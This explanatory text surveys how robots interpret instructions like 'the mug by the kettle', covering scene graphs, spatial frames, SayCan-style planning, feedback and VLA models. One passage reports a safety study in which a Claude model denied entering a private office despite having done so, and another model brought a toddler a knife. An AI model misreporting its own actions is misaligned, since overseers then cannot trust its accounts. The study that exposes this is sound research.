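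These shares may not hold in a kitchen. Many of the folders were named with a single letter, which made them easy to describe directly, but mugs rarely have names. The counts also include attempts to correct a misunderstanding, such as "No, one to the right of it". Still, people in a kitchen would probably also start with an obvious feature, and add a relation when two mugs look alike.

Models also find features easier than relations. Gao and colleagues scored them on several kinds of description, with 1,000 examples of each:

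| What the description requires | Grounding DINO | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute, such as colour | 47.5% | 76.6% |
| A position relative to a different object | 43.3% | 76.1% |
| Analysing several objects together | 35.0% | 68.9% |
| Recognising that no object fits | 0.1% | 15.8% |

The last row is the most worrying for a live agent. As Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit explain, the standard task assumes that every description fits exactly one object, and only newer versions allow for several or none. A model trained on the standard task will tend to return a box whatever the picture shows. If someone asks for a mug that has been taken away, it may choose the sugar bowl. An agent that can tell when nothing fits, or when two mugs fit equally well, can ask the speaker what they meant.

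### Keeping objects and relations in a graph

Phrases that refer to earlier events require information that a single picture can't supply. For example, "the mug I used this morning" may look just like the one beside it. A scene graph can hold this information. It records objects as nodes and relations such as "next to" as links between them, and a program can add facts to a node as things happen.

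Kim and colleagues built such a graph into Speech-to-Spatial, a system that listens to a remote helper and places an arrow over the object the helper means. If the helper says "the blue mug left of the kettle we moved earlier", one model transcribes the speech, and GPT-4.1 splits the sentence into a target (mug), a feature (blue), an anchor (kettle), a relation (left of) and an earlier event (moved). Gemini 2.5 Flash finds the objects in the camera image and describes them. The program makes a node for each object and links it to others within half a metre, using six relations: left, right, above, below, in front of and behind. It works these out from the objects' 3D centre points.

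Each node also records what people have done to the object and when, so the program can find the kettle that someone moved. To find the mug, the program compares the embedding of the spoken description with those of the nodes and keeps the five best candidates that also fit the relation and the history. A language model chooses one, and another check tests whether it meets every condition. If it doesn't, the system displays the helper's words without an arrow to avoid pointing at the wrong thing.

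Eighteen people tested the resulting guidance in a headset, with eight patterned virtual cubes on a desk. They had to find a cube or move it to a described position. They heard each instruction, and sometimes also saw an arrow with either the full text of the instruction or a short summary.

| | Voice only | Voice, arrow and full text | Voice, arrow and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find a cube | 4.33 s | 4.08 s | 3.25 s |
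| Time to move a cube | 9.31 s | 7.94 s | 6.33 s |
| Cubes moved correctly | 64.4% | 67.6% | 73.1% |

The summary version was clearly faster than voice alone in both tasks. When people only had to find a cube, though, the arrow with the full text had no statistically significant advantage over voice. Some of the benefit may come from the shorter text, and Kim and colleagues did not test an arrow alone. They also prepared the guidance before the study, so the times exclude the system's processing delay and probably most of its mistakes.

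In a separate test of the live system's reliability, the same participants spoke 81 requests of their own, and the system handled 63 (77.8%). It fell back on showing the text for 11 and failed to recognise the speech in 7. It could not handle "second to the right of" or "in between", which need more than one link of the graph. "By" isn't one of the six relations either, although the half-metre limit roughly approximates it. What counts as "by" depends on the objects, since half a metre is close for two armchairs but not for two mugs.

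### Whose left

"Left" needs a frame of reference, a point of view from which to judge directions. Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of frame. In a viewer-centred frame, "left" means to the left as seen by someone looking at the scene. An object-centred frame uses the object's own orientation, which works for a car or a chair because each has a front. An environment-centred frame uses the surroundings, as in "on the window side" or "to the north".

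A kettle has no obvious front, so "the mug left of the kettle" usually depends on a viewer, even though it doesn't mention one. If r is an arrow of length one pointing to the viewer's right, the mug is on the left when

(p_mug − p_kettle) · r < 0

where p stands for an object's position. Put the mug at 0.2 metres along the counter and the kettle at 0.5. For someone in front of the counter, r points along it and the result is −0.3, so the mug is on the left. For a robot on the opposite side, r points the other way and the result is +0.3, which puts the mug on the right. From the end of the counter the result is zero, and the mug is in front of the kettle or behind it.

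The camera on a pair of glasses has roughly the same view as the wearer, so the glasses can often use that view to interpret "left". A robot facing its owner would get "left" wrong if it used its own camera's view, so it has to estimate where the speaker is standing. Even then, the speaker may have described the scene from the robot's point of view. Speech-to-Spatial fixes its directions to the coordinate axes of the session, so "left" can become wrong when the user walks round the table. One participant's request for an object "to the right of what I'm viewing" failed. When the frame of reference is unclear, a mug's colour is a much safer guide than which side of the kettle it is on.

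### "This one" and "over there"

Deixis is reference that depends on the situation, as in "this one" or "over there". These words describe almost nothing that the system could match against the picture, so it needs to know where the speaker is pointing or looking. Richard Bolt's "Put-That-There" (1980) let a user move shapes on a large display by speaking and pointing. Kim and colleagues describe it as treating words like "that" as temporary variables, which the pointing gesture fills in. When the user says "that", the system stores the object the user is pointing at, and when the user says "there", it stores a position.

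GazePointAR, which Jaewook Lee and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the idea to an assistant in an augmented reality headset. It uses eye gaze, pointing gestures and the earlier conversation to work out what a pronoun refers to. Someone can look at a bottle and ask "what is this?" The objects are now part of an ordinary room, so the system has to recognise them as well as work out where the user is looking or pointing.

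Errors in tracking the direction someone is pointing matter more when the object is farther away. If the measured direction is off by an angle θ, it misses an object at distance D by about D · tan θ. If two mugs stand with their centres 12 centimetres apart, a miss of more than 6 centimetres towards the other mug makes the wrong one the closer match. That takes an error of nearly 7 degrees at half a metre, but only 1.7 degrees at two metres. People also may not point exactly at what they mean, and better sensors can't correct that.

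Timing is also a problem. People's eyes move several times a second, so a speaker may already be looking at the dishwasher when they say "this mug". The system has to match each word with where the speaker was looking at the relevant moment, which may be slightly earlier.

Even a short description can make up for poor tracking. Suppose the gaze data favour a white mug over a blue one by 60% to 40%, and the speaker says "this blue one". If speakers are nine times as likely to say "blue" when they mean the blue mug as when they mean the white one, and the two clues are independent, the program can multiply the probabilities. The blue mug gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the white mug gets 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the probability that the speaker means the blue mug is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%.

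## Choosing among a robot's skills and checking the result

Once the robot has located the right mug, it still has to work out which movements will get the mug into the dishwasher, and in what order. In a modular system, a language model plans the steps while other components perceive the scene and move the arm. Each step is usually a ready-made skill, such as "pick up the mug". The components exchange text, scores or coordinates, so an engineer can often trace an error to one component and replace that component without retraining the rest. But the planner can only use the information that the other components pass to it.

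### Multiplying usefulness by feasibility

A language model trained only on text may propose steps a robot can't take. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks a robot for help. The model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen doesn't have one. Their system, SayCan, avoids this by giving each of the robot's skills two scores.

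The first score comes from the language model. Instead of letting it write a plan freely, SayCan takes a fixed list of skill descriptions and reads off how probable the model finds each one as the next step. The second comes from a value function, a neural network that uses the current camera image to estimate whether a skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. Ahn and colleagues trained the value functions with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is simply the probability of success. They treat it as a measure of affordance, which means what an object or situation allows a given agent to do. SayCan multiplies the scores and chooses the skill with the highest product:

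k* = argmaxₖ p(dₖ | i) · p(cₖ | s, dₖ)

Here i is the instruction, s is the current state, dₖ is the description of skill k, and cₖ means that the skill succeeds. Suppose the robot is standing at the dishwasher, too far from the counter to reach the mug:

| Skill | Usefulness, from the language model | Feasibility, from the value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the mug" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
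| "Go to the counter" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| "Open the dishwasher" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

The robot goes to the counter, although the language model gave "pick up the mug" a higher score. SayCan then adds "go to the counter" to the plan and scores every skill again. Now that the mug is within reach, "pick up the mug" should get the highest combined score. SayCan repeats this process until the chosen step is "done".

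With this rule, the robot looks only one step ahead, so a one-armed robot might pick up the mug first and have no free hand to open the dishwasher door. Ahn and colleagues' robot had a similar problem with a drawer. It had to take out a bag of chips, put it on the counter, close the drawer and pick the bag up again. The formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, but a failed grasp can knock the mug over and leave the robot worse off.

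SayCan's language model receives no image. The camera affects the choice of skill only through one number per skill, its feasibility score. If two mugs are in reach, "pick up the mug" may get a high score, but the score doesn't indicate which mug is by the kettle.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions with 15 objects, using PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. A plan or run counted as successful if at least two of three people approved it. In a mock kitchen, where the skills had been learned, the system chose a correct plan 84% of the time and carried out the instruction 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so planning evidently transferred better than movement. For explicit requests such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter", the share of correct plans was 93% in both kitchens, but the share of successful runs fell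 from 87% in the mock kitchen to 47% in the real one.

Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that tested whether the plan suited the robot's current situation, such as when the robot was already holding the can it was asked to put on the counter. SayCan planned seven of these correctly (64%), compared with two (18%) without value functions. The sample is small, but these are the cases in which planning depends most on information about the present scene.

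Of SayCan's errors, 65% came from the language model and 35% from the feasibility estimates. On long tasks, the language model often ended the plan too early, for instance after the robot had brought only one of two objects. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, a smaller model, reduced the share of correct plans to 70% and the share of successful runs to 61%.

### Programs, spatial fields and keypoints

A skill called "pick up the mug" leaves no room for details such as which mug to take or how to hold it. Code as Policies, a system from the same period, has the language model write a program instead. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the program calls ready-made functions for perception and control. For the mug instruction, such a program could ask a detector for every mug and kettle, then calculate the distance between each mug and the kettle:

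distance = ‖p_mug − p_kettle‖

If one mug is 0.15 metres from the kettle and another is 0.6 metres away, the program selects the first and sends its position to a grasping function. It can also include conditions, such as opening the dishwasher only if the door is shut.

To do this, the program needs correct labels and accurate positions from perception, in coordinates the arm can use. If they are wrong, it will usually still run without an error. If the detector labels the sugar bowl as a mug, the program can calculate the bowl's distance correctly and still put it in the dishwasher.

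VoxPoser gives language more influence over the robot's path. It builds a spatial field, which assigns a value to each small region of space around the robot, and a motion planner uses these values to choose a path. Suppose the straight path to the mug is 50 centimetres long and passes close to a hot kettle for 10 of them. If the planner counts 1 point per centimetre of travel and the field adds 4 points per centimetre near the kettle, the straight path totals 50 + 40 = 90 points. A 65-centimetre detour that avoids the kettle totals 65, so the planner takes the detour because its total is lower.

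In this example, perception has to supply the kettle's position and full three-dimensional extent, including the side facing away from the camera. If the detector misses the kettle, the field has no added penalty there, and the planner sends the arm along the straight path. The field also has to change when someone moves the kettle.

ReKep works with keypoints, chosen spots on objects that software tracks from frame to frame. It represents what the robot should do as relations between these points, which an optimiser uses to work out a movement. To place a mug upside down, one could mark the centre of its rim, r, and the centre of its base, b, and require

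z_r < z_b and ‖(x_r, y_r) − (x_b, y_b)‖ ≈ 0

where z is height and x and y are the horizontal coordinates. The rim must be below the base, and the two must line up vertically. A single target position could not express this, because the mug can occupy the same place either way up.

The tracker has to follow both points while the mug turns and the gripper covers part of it. If it swaps the rim and the base, an upright mug will satisfy the equations even though it will collect dirty water.

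More recent systems let a general model use such components as tools. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) points out that research groups keep rebuilding their own prompts, interfaces and error-recovery methods, which makes it hard to apply lessons from one robot to another. An agent can call on open VLMs, which can already point at objects, and on standard software that converts camera coordinates into arm positions.

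*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a humanoid. In a common design, a VLM gives instructions to a VLA, which sends commands to a whole-body controller. HomeBody leaves out the VLA, so the VLM directly calls skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. With OpenAI's GPT Astra as the planner, a Unitree G1 humanoid collected coffee bags and threw out spoiled cartons in a kitchen it had not seen before. The demonstration shows that a general model can combine such skills in a new room, but it doesn't establish how often it would succeed.

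### Telling the planner what happened

SayCan adds a skill to its plan whether or not the skill worked. If the gripper misses the mug, the plan still lists "pick up the mug", and the language model may choose the next step as if the robot were holding it. A value function might give "put the mug in the rack" a low score when the gripper is empty, but Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system may lack the feedback it needs after a failure.

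*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding the results to the language model's prompt. After each skill, the system can insert a line stating whether the skill succeeded or which objects are present. The language model then uses these lines when choosing the next skill, without extra training.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with SayCan in 120 runs in an office kitchen. In some runs, people deliberately interfered to make a skill fail:

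| Task | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects, no interference | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Moving around and handling objects, no interference | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Moving around and handling objects, with interference | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Using drawers, no interference | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
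| Using drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Overall | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Each row comes from only a few runs, but the reports helped most when something had gone wrong. SayCan rarely recovered from interference because it had no explicit way to decide to try again. The figures in the last column are probably better than they would be if the robot relied on its own perception, because a person supplied the object reports.

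In a separate test, an ordinary object detector supplied the reports. A robot arm had to finish a stack of blocks or sort food from condiments, while Huang and colleagues added small random errors to its movements. A planner that received a list of objects only at the start succeeded in 20% of runs. The success rate rose to 45% with an updated list, 40% with reports of success or failure, and 90% with both. The two kinds of report solve different problems. A new object list can include a mug that was hidden behind a kettle, while a failure report can prompt the robot to repeat a missed grasp.

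Even an accurate report on the last action can omit damage to earlier work. A robot may place a second mug correctly but knock the first one off the rack. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the robot stacked all the blocks in 10% of runs when the planner received object lists and reports on the latest action. The figure rose to 26% when a description of which parts of the task were complete replaced the action reports.

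### From noticing a failure to recovering

A robot can detect a failure without doing anything useful about it, so Guo and colleagues distinguish between noticing an error, changing a later action because of it and achieving a better result. Vision-language success detectors notice errors by estimating whether the robot has completed the task described in words. AHA also explains what went wrong. An explanation such as "the gripper closed before it reached the handle" is more helpful than "failed", but only if the planner or controller uses it to change the next attempt. Guo and colleagues audited 105 papers and found only 30 in which an observed outcome changed a later decision or attempt.

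Recovery can matter a great deal over several steps. Suppose each skill succeeds 70% of the time. A detector catches 80% of failures and never rejects a success, and the robot gets one more attempt with the same 70% chance. The chance of completing a step is then

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.868

The chance of completing all five steps rises from about 17% to 49%. The 49% figure holds only if the second attempt is as likely to work as the first. For example, if the mug is too heavy for the arm, repeating the same grasp will not help.

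In a similar test, Huang and colleagues asked a robot to put any two blocks in a bowl and made one block too heavy to lift. After a hint that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot completed the task. But replacing the mug by the kettle with a lighter one would disobey the instruction, so the robot should tell its owner what went wrong.

The detector can also make mistakes. If it reports a failure after a successful grasp, the robot may try to pick up a mug it is already holding. A false report of success is usually worse, because the planner continues with incorrect information about the scene, and the robot may move its empty gripper to the dishwasher.

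Newer general models still depend on feedback. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes a simulated test called RoboColiseum. When researchers removed reports of how far each movement had deviated from its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%. The robot also spent much longer correcting itself, as the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

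The researchers also removed the record of earlier steps. In a task of putting a block into a box, the full system succeeded with all four arrangements tested, but the version without a record succeeded with only two. In both failures, the robot picked up the block and then kept trying to place it in the same way. Four arrangements are very few, but the behaviour makes sense because a model with no record of its last attempt is likely to choose the same one again.

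### Tracking progress during a movement

Checking only after a skill has finished can be too late, for instance if the robot is pouring coffee. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google VLM, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, that monitors video while another model controls the robot. Developers connect it to a VLA, a navigation program or other tools, and it decides which to use and when to start the next step.

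Hansen and Xu tested two ways of tracking a task. In one, progress classification, the model places a moment in a video in one of five brackets, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This can help a robot notice that it has stopped making progress, but the last bracket includes both nearly finished and completed tasks. A mug balanced on the edge of the rack might belong in the same bracket as one safely in place.

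The other method, moment finding, identifies when an event happens. In Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, an example prompt tells the model to return the time in seconds at which the robot completed the task, or an empty value if it didn't. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That timing is accurate enough for deciding when to close the dishwasher, but not always for pouring. At 40 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add about 38 millilitres to the cup.

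Gemini Robotics ER 2 also uses video to detect failures, so it can identify a slip or a spill that a single image might not show. These results concern detection and timing, and a robot that reliably detects when it has dropped a mug may still be unable to pick it up. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

### Language models driving a humanoid

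General language models can now write much of a robot's control code themselves. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and putting a dish in a dishwasher.

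For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes and could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. The firm then tested it in ten new scenes, changing the room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody or the height of the shelf. Each test started with a fresh copy of the practice files, so the model could not carry over what it learned from one test scene to the next. The results therefore measure what a model can do after a little practice, during which it has a chance to write a skill if it lacks a suitable one.

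OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100.

Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano, at adding numbers on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart, and every model succeeded in all its walking episodes. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

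The dishwasher task is very close to the running example, but the models got only five dishes into the rack across 90 episodes. The instruction was to move "the dish from the table", which seems to need much less interpretation than "the mug by the kettle". Gripping the dish and placing it in the rack were probably the harder parts.

Tests on physical robots add wear, imperfect sensors and objects that bend in unexpected ways. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a test in which the robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Progress on real robots is clearly fast, but the tasks differ too much from those of Artificial Analysis for the gap between 61% and 41%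 to show how much performance drops from simulation to reality.

### Missing skills and wrong descriptions

A good plan helps little if the robot can't carry out its steps. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer skills to SayCan, the system planned all 21 test requests correctly but completed only 33% of them. In Anthropic's tests, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Newer results from Artificial Analysis suggest that models are becoming less dependent on such help, at least for some tasks.

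Sometimes the robot has the necessary movements but the model chooses the wrong way to use them. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a cooking pot but didn't work out where to grip it, so the robot held it awkwardly. With an added instruction to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. An extra sentence was enough here, but a robot that can't close its fingers firmly enough needs a better controller or different hardware.

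As with live video, a text description can leave out details the model needs. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time when it chose preset movements from text descriptions, but 90% on a harder test when it controlled the robot using camera images. The second method changed both the model's input and how it could move the robot, so the images may not explain the whole improvement. Each episode cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust the system for the model's delay. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting language models to robots, warns that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems.

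A planner can make mistakes even with an accurate description. Huang and colleagues found that their planner sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that weren't there. Checking the plan against a model of the environment, as SayPlan does, can catch such errors before the robot moves, if that model is correct.

Mistakes about the scene can also make a robot dangerous. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

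In another of their scenarios, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, even though it knew or suspected it had gone in. This is a problem for any system whose planner also reports the outcome. A separate success detector would be a safer way to check whether the mug reached the rack than the planner's own account.

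## Training one model to turn camera images and instructions into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) removes most of the hand-overs between the components of a modular system. One neural network takes in the camera images and the sentence "put the mug by the kettle in the dishwasher", and its output goes to the motors. No separate step names the mug or marks its position, so the network has to work out internally which mug is meant. It learns to do this from recordings of people steering robots through similar tasks.

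### From a VLM to a robot policy

Engineers usually begin with a finished VLM, which can already recognise a mug and a kettle in a photograph. Then they collect demonstrations. A person operates the robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and every command, and someone labels the recording with an instruction. Training adjusts the network so that it gives a high probability to the commands the person chose. For a recording with instruction ℓ, observations oₜ and actions aₜ, it lowers the loss

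L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, ℓ)

The formula rewards the network for copying the person, whether or not the mug ends up in the dishwasher. It also doesn't force the network to use ℓ. If every recording showed a counter with a single mug, the network could learn to grab whatever mug it sees, regardless of ℓ.

Web pretraining should make up for the shortage of robot data. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) point out in *RT-2* that the best VLMs learn from billions of images and words, a scale that robot data is unlikely to reach soon. Their own demonstrations came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. Each label consisted of a verb and one or more nouns, such as "pick" and "7up can", and none described an object by its relation to another. RT-2 could still pick up the object closest to a second one, the kind of relation expressed by "the mug by the kettle". When the researchers had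 it write out its reasoning before acting, it chose a rock as an improvised hammer.

According to Brohan and colleagues, RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data, but it applied the skills in its robot data to new objects and places. A robot that has only set mugs down upright would therefore not learn to turn them over from photographs of dish racks, even if it could describe such a rack. The researchers also kept web data in the training mix alongside the robot data, which produced policies that coped better with unfamiliar situations than policies trained on robot data alone.

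### Writing movements as tokens

RT-2 outputs each movement as eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three the change in its rotation, and one how far it opens. The eighth indicates whether the task is over. Each of the other seven stands for one of 256 equal bins that divide the range of possible values.

Suppose sideways movement can range from −10 to +10 centimetres. Dividing that range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.08 centimetres wide. A movement of 3 centimetres to the right is 13 centimetres above the bottom of the range. Since 13 × 256 / 20 = 166.4, it falls in bin 166, counting from zero. The middle of that bin is 3.008 centimetres, so the rounding error here is less than a tenth of a millimetre, which hardly matters for a mug.

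The model then writes the bin numbers as tokens. Brohan and colleagues used two VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In PaLM-E, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to the bin numbers. While the model controls a robot, the program restricts it to these tokens, because the motors can't execute English words.

This method needs no new network parts, but it is slow because the model produces tokens one after another. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and produced one to three movement commands a second. A version with five billion parameters produced about five commands a second. At three commands a second, an arm moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 10 centimetres between commands. A two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers per command and 50 commands a second would need 700 tokens for each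 second of movement. The company Physical Intelligence later reduced the number of tokens in π0-FAST, a version of its π0 model, by compressing the commands before turning them into tokens.

### Refining a chunk from noise

The original π0 combines PaliGemma, a VLM with three billion parameters, with an "action expert", a network of 300 million parameters that handles movement (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*). The model takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and outputs an action chunk of 50 commands without writing them as tokens. At 50 commands a second, the chunk covers one second of movement.

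The action expert uses a technique called flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of the 50 commands and refines them in ten steps until they form a usable movement:

A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

A(τ) is the current estimate of the whole chunk, and o is the observation, which here includes the instruction. τ runs from 0, where the chunk is pure noise, to 1, where it is finished, and the step size δ is 0.1. The network predicts the "velocity" v, which is how fast and in what direction the estimate should change, not the speed of the arm.

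To train the network, the researchers take a chunk A from a demonstration and mix it with random noise ε:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network sees the mixture and learns to predict A − ε, the straight line from the noise to the demonstrated movement. (Black and colleagues print the difference the other way round, but their update rule only works with this sign.)

Take one number in the chunk, scaled so that most values lie between −1 and 1. The demonstrator's value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At τ = 0.3, the mixture is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.04, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. One step gives

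−0.04 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.08

and six more steps of the same size bring the value to 0.8. In a real kitchen there is no demonstration to aim for, so the network has to infer the velocity from the images, the instruction and its current estimate. It updates every number in the chunk at once.

Starting from noise helps when there are several good ways to move. Suppose half the demonstrators reached round the kettle on the left and half on the right. A network that learned the average of their paths would steer the gripper into the kettle. With flow matching, some starting noise leads to the left-hand path and some to the right-hand one. RT-2's tokens can also represent both options, but π0 generates movements faster because its large VLM processes the images and instruction once, and only the small action expert runs ten times.

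Black and colleagues trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations from seven robot set-ups and 68 tasks, plus a public collection of data from 22 robots. They then trained it on a smaller, carefully chosen set of demonstrations for difficult tasks such as folding laundry. These demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them would not learn how to recover from one.

The successor, π0.5, uses both output methods. It learns to write movements as tokens in the first phase of training and gains an action expert that uses flow matching in the second. It also writes a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the mug", before generating the movement.

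### How long a chunk should be

A long chunk makes motion smooth because the network plans the whole reach at once. If it replans every few movements, it may start round the left of the kettle and then switch to the right. But a robot working through a long chunk is acting on an old image. The table assumes that the robot executes 50 commands a second and stands still for the 150 milliseconds that π0.5 takes to compute each chunk. The last column gives the longest possible delay between someone moving the mug and the arm responding.

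| Movements carried out before the next image | Share of time spent waiting | Slowest reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 1.30 s |
| 25 | 23% | 0.80 s |
| 10 | 43% | 0.50 s |

Real-time chunking, which researchers at Physical Intelligence introduced in 2025, removes the waiting by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. Suppose the robot takes a new image after movement 25 of 50 and will make eight more movements before the new chunk is ready. The program treats those eight, numbers 26 to 33, as fixed and has the model fill in the rest, much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a picture.

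It does this during the refinement, by nudging the estimate towards the old chunk at each of the ten steps. The pull is strongest on movements 26 to 33, which the robot will have made by the time the refinement ends. It weakens over movements 34 to 50, which the model may change to suit the new image, and there is no pull on movements 51 to 75. If the old chunk went round the left of the kettle, the new one will normally continue on the left. With a new image every 25 movements, the slowest reaction falls from 0.80 to about 0.65 seconds and the arm never stops.

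The robot can't change the eight fixed movements in response to new events, so a faster model still helps. Calculating the nudges also takes some time. A later version avoids this calculation by training the model to continue from a given set of opening movements. *FluentAct* (2026) looks for more efficient continuations, and *πR²* (2026) aims for policies that react faster.

### A slow model and a fast one

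A large model may take a second or more to interpret "the mug by the kettle," but a gripper closing on a handle needs corrections many times a second. Some designers therefore split the work between two networks.

In Hi Robot, a 2025 system from Physical Intelligence, the slow network is a VLM that turns camera images and the user's request into a simple command, such as "pick up the blue mug". A version of π0 carries out the command. The VLM runs again about once a second, or as soon as the user speaks. If the user says "not that one", the VLM can replace the command with "put the blue mug down", so π0 doesn't have to process the ambiguous phrase "that one".

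GR00T N1, which NVIDIA released for humanoid robots in March 2025, also has a VLM and a movement network, but the VLM sends the movement network vectors instead of sentences. The VLM runs about 10 times a second and the movement network 120 times. NVIDIA trained the two together, so the VLM could learn to pass on whatever information helps the movement, including details that are hard to put into words, such as the exact angle of a handle.

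A sentence is easier to check, because a person or a program can read "pick up the white mug" and stop the robot before it touches the wrong one. But a sentence can leave out information the fast network needs, such as which of two mugs to pick up. Both designs also leave the fast network with an outdated goal for a while. If someone takes the blue mug away just after Hi Robot's VLM has run, π0 receives images of the empty counter at once but keeps its old command for up to a second.

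A single VLA can do some of this reasoning itself. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model can break a long task into shorter segments before it moves. In Google's newer systems, Gemini Robotics ER 2 does this planning instead.

### New objects, rooms and wording

A household robot has to work in kitchens its developers have never seen. *π0.5* (2025) tested this by sending mobile robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Only a small share of the examples in the model's first phase of training came from such robots doing housework, and the rest came from other robots, the web and similar sources. With recordings from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as one trained in that home. Web data mattered most when the instruction named a kind of object missing from the robot data, the benefit RT-2's designers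 had hoped for.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* separates the kinds of novelty. Its scores measure how far the robot got with a task, with 1 as the maximum:

| What was new | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Nothing, conditions as in training | 0.83 |
| The look of the scene | 0.81 |
| The instruction | 0.76 |
| The whole task | 0.70 |
| The movement required | 0.54 |

Changing the tablecloth barely affected the score, and new wording had only a modest effect. The score fell most when the robot had to adapt its movements. This fits what Brohan and colleagues found for RT-2, and it suggests that a VLA in an unfamiliar kitchen is more likely to mishandle a mug than to misunderstand the word "mug".

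Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, extended control from the upper body to a whole humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which someone told the Apollo 2 robot to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put it in the right place. The instruction resembles the dishwasher one, with a phrase that singles out one bin. This is only one demonstration, and Parada says the robots need to become faster.

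The website gmagazine compiled success rates for the model from Google's documents. Apollo 2 succeeded in 76.3% of pick-ups from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With a five-fingered hand, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The two instructions have nearly the same wording and concern the same object, so the gap almost certainly comes from the movement. Success rates for the other tasks with this hand were 44%, 40% and 32%. All five figures are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts per task. If there were 25, a measured 40% is compatible with a true success rate between about 23% and 59%.

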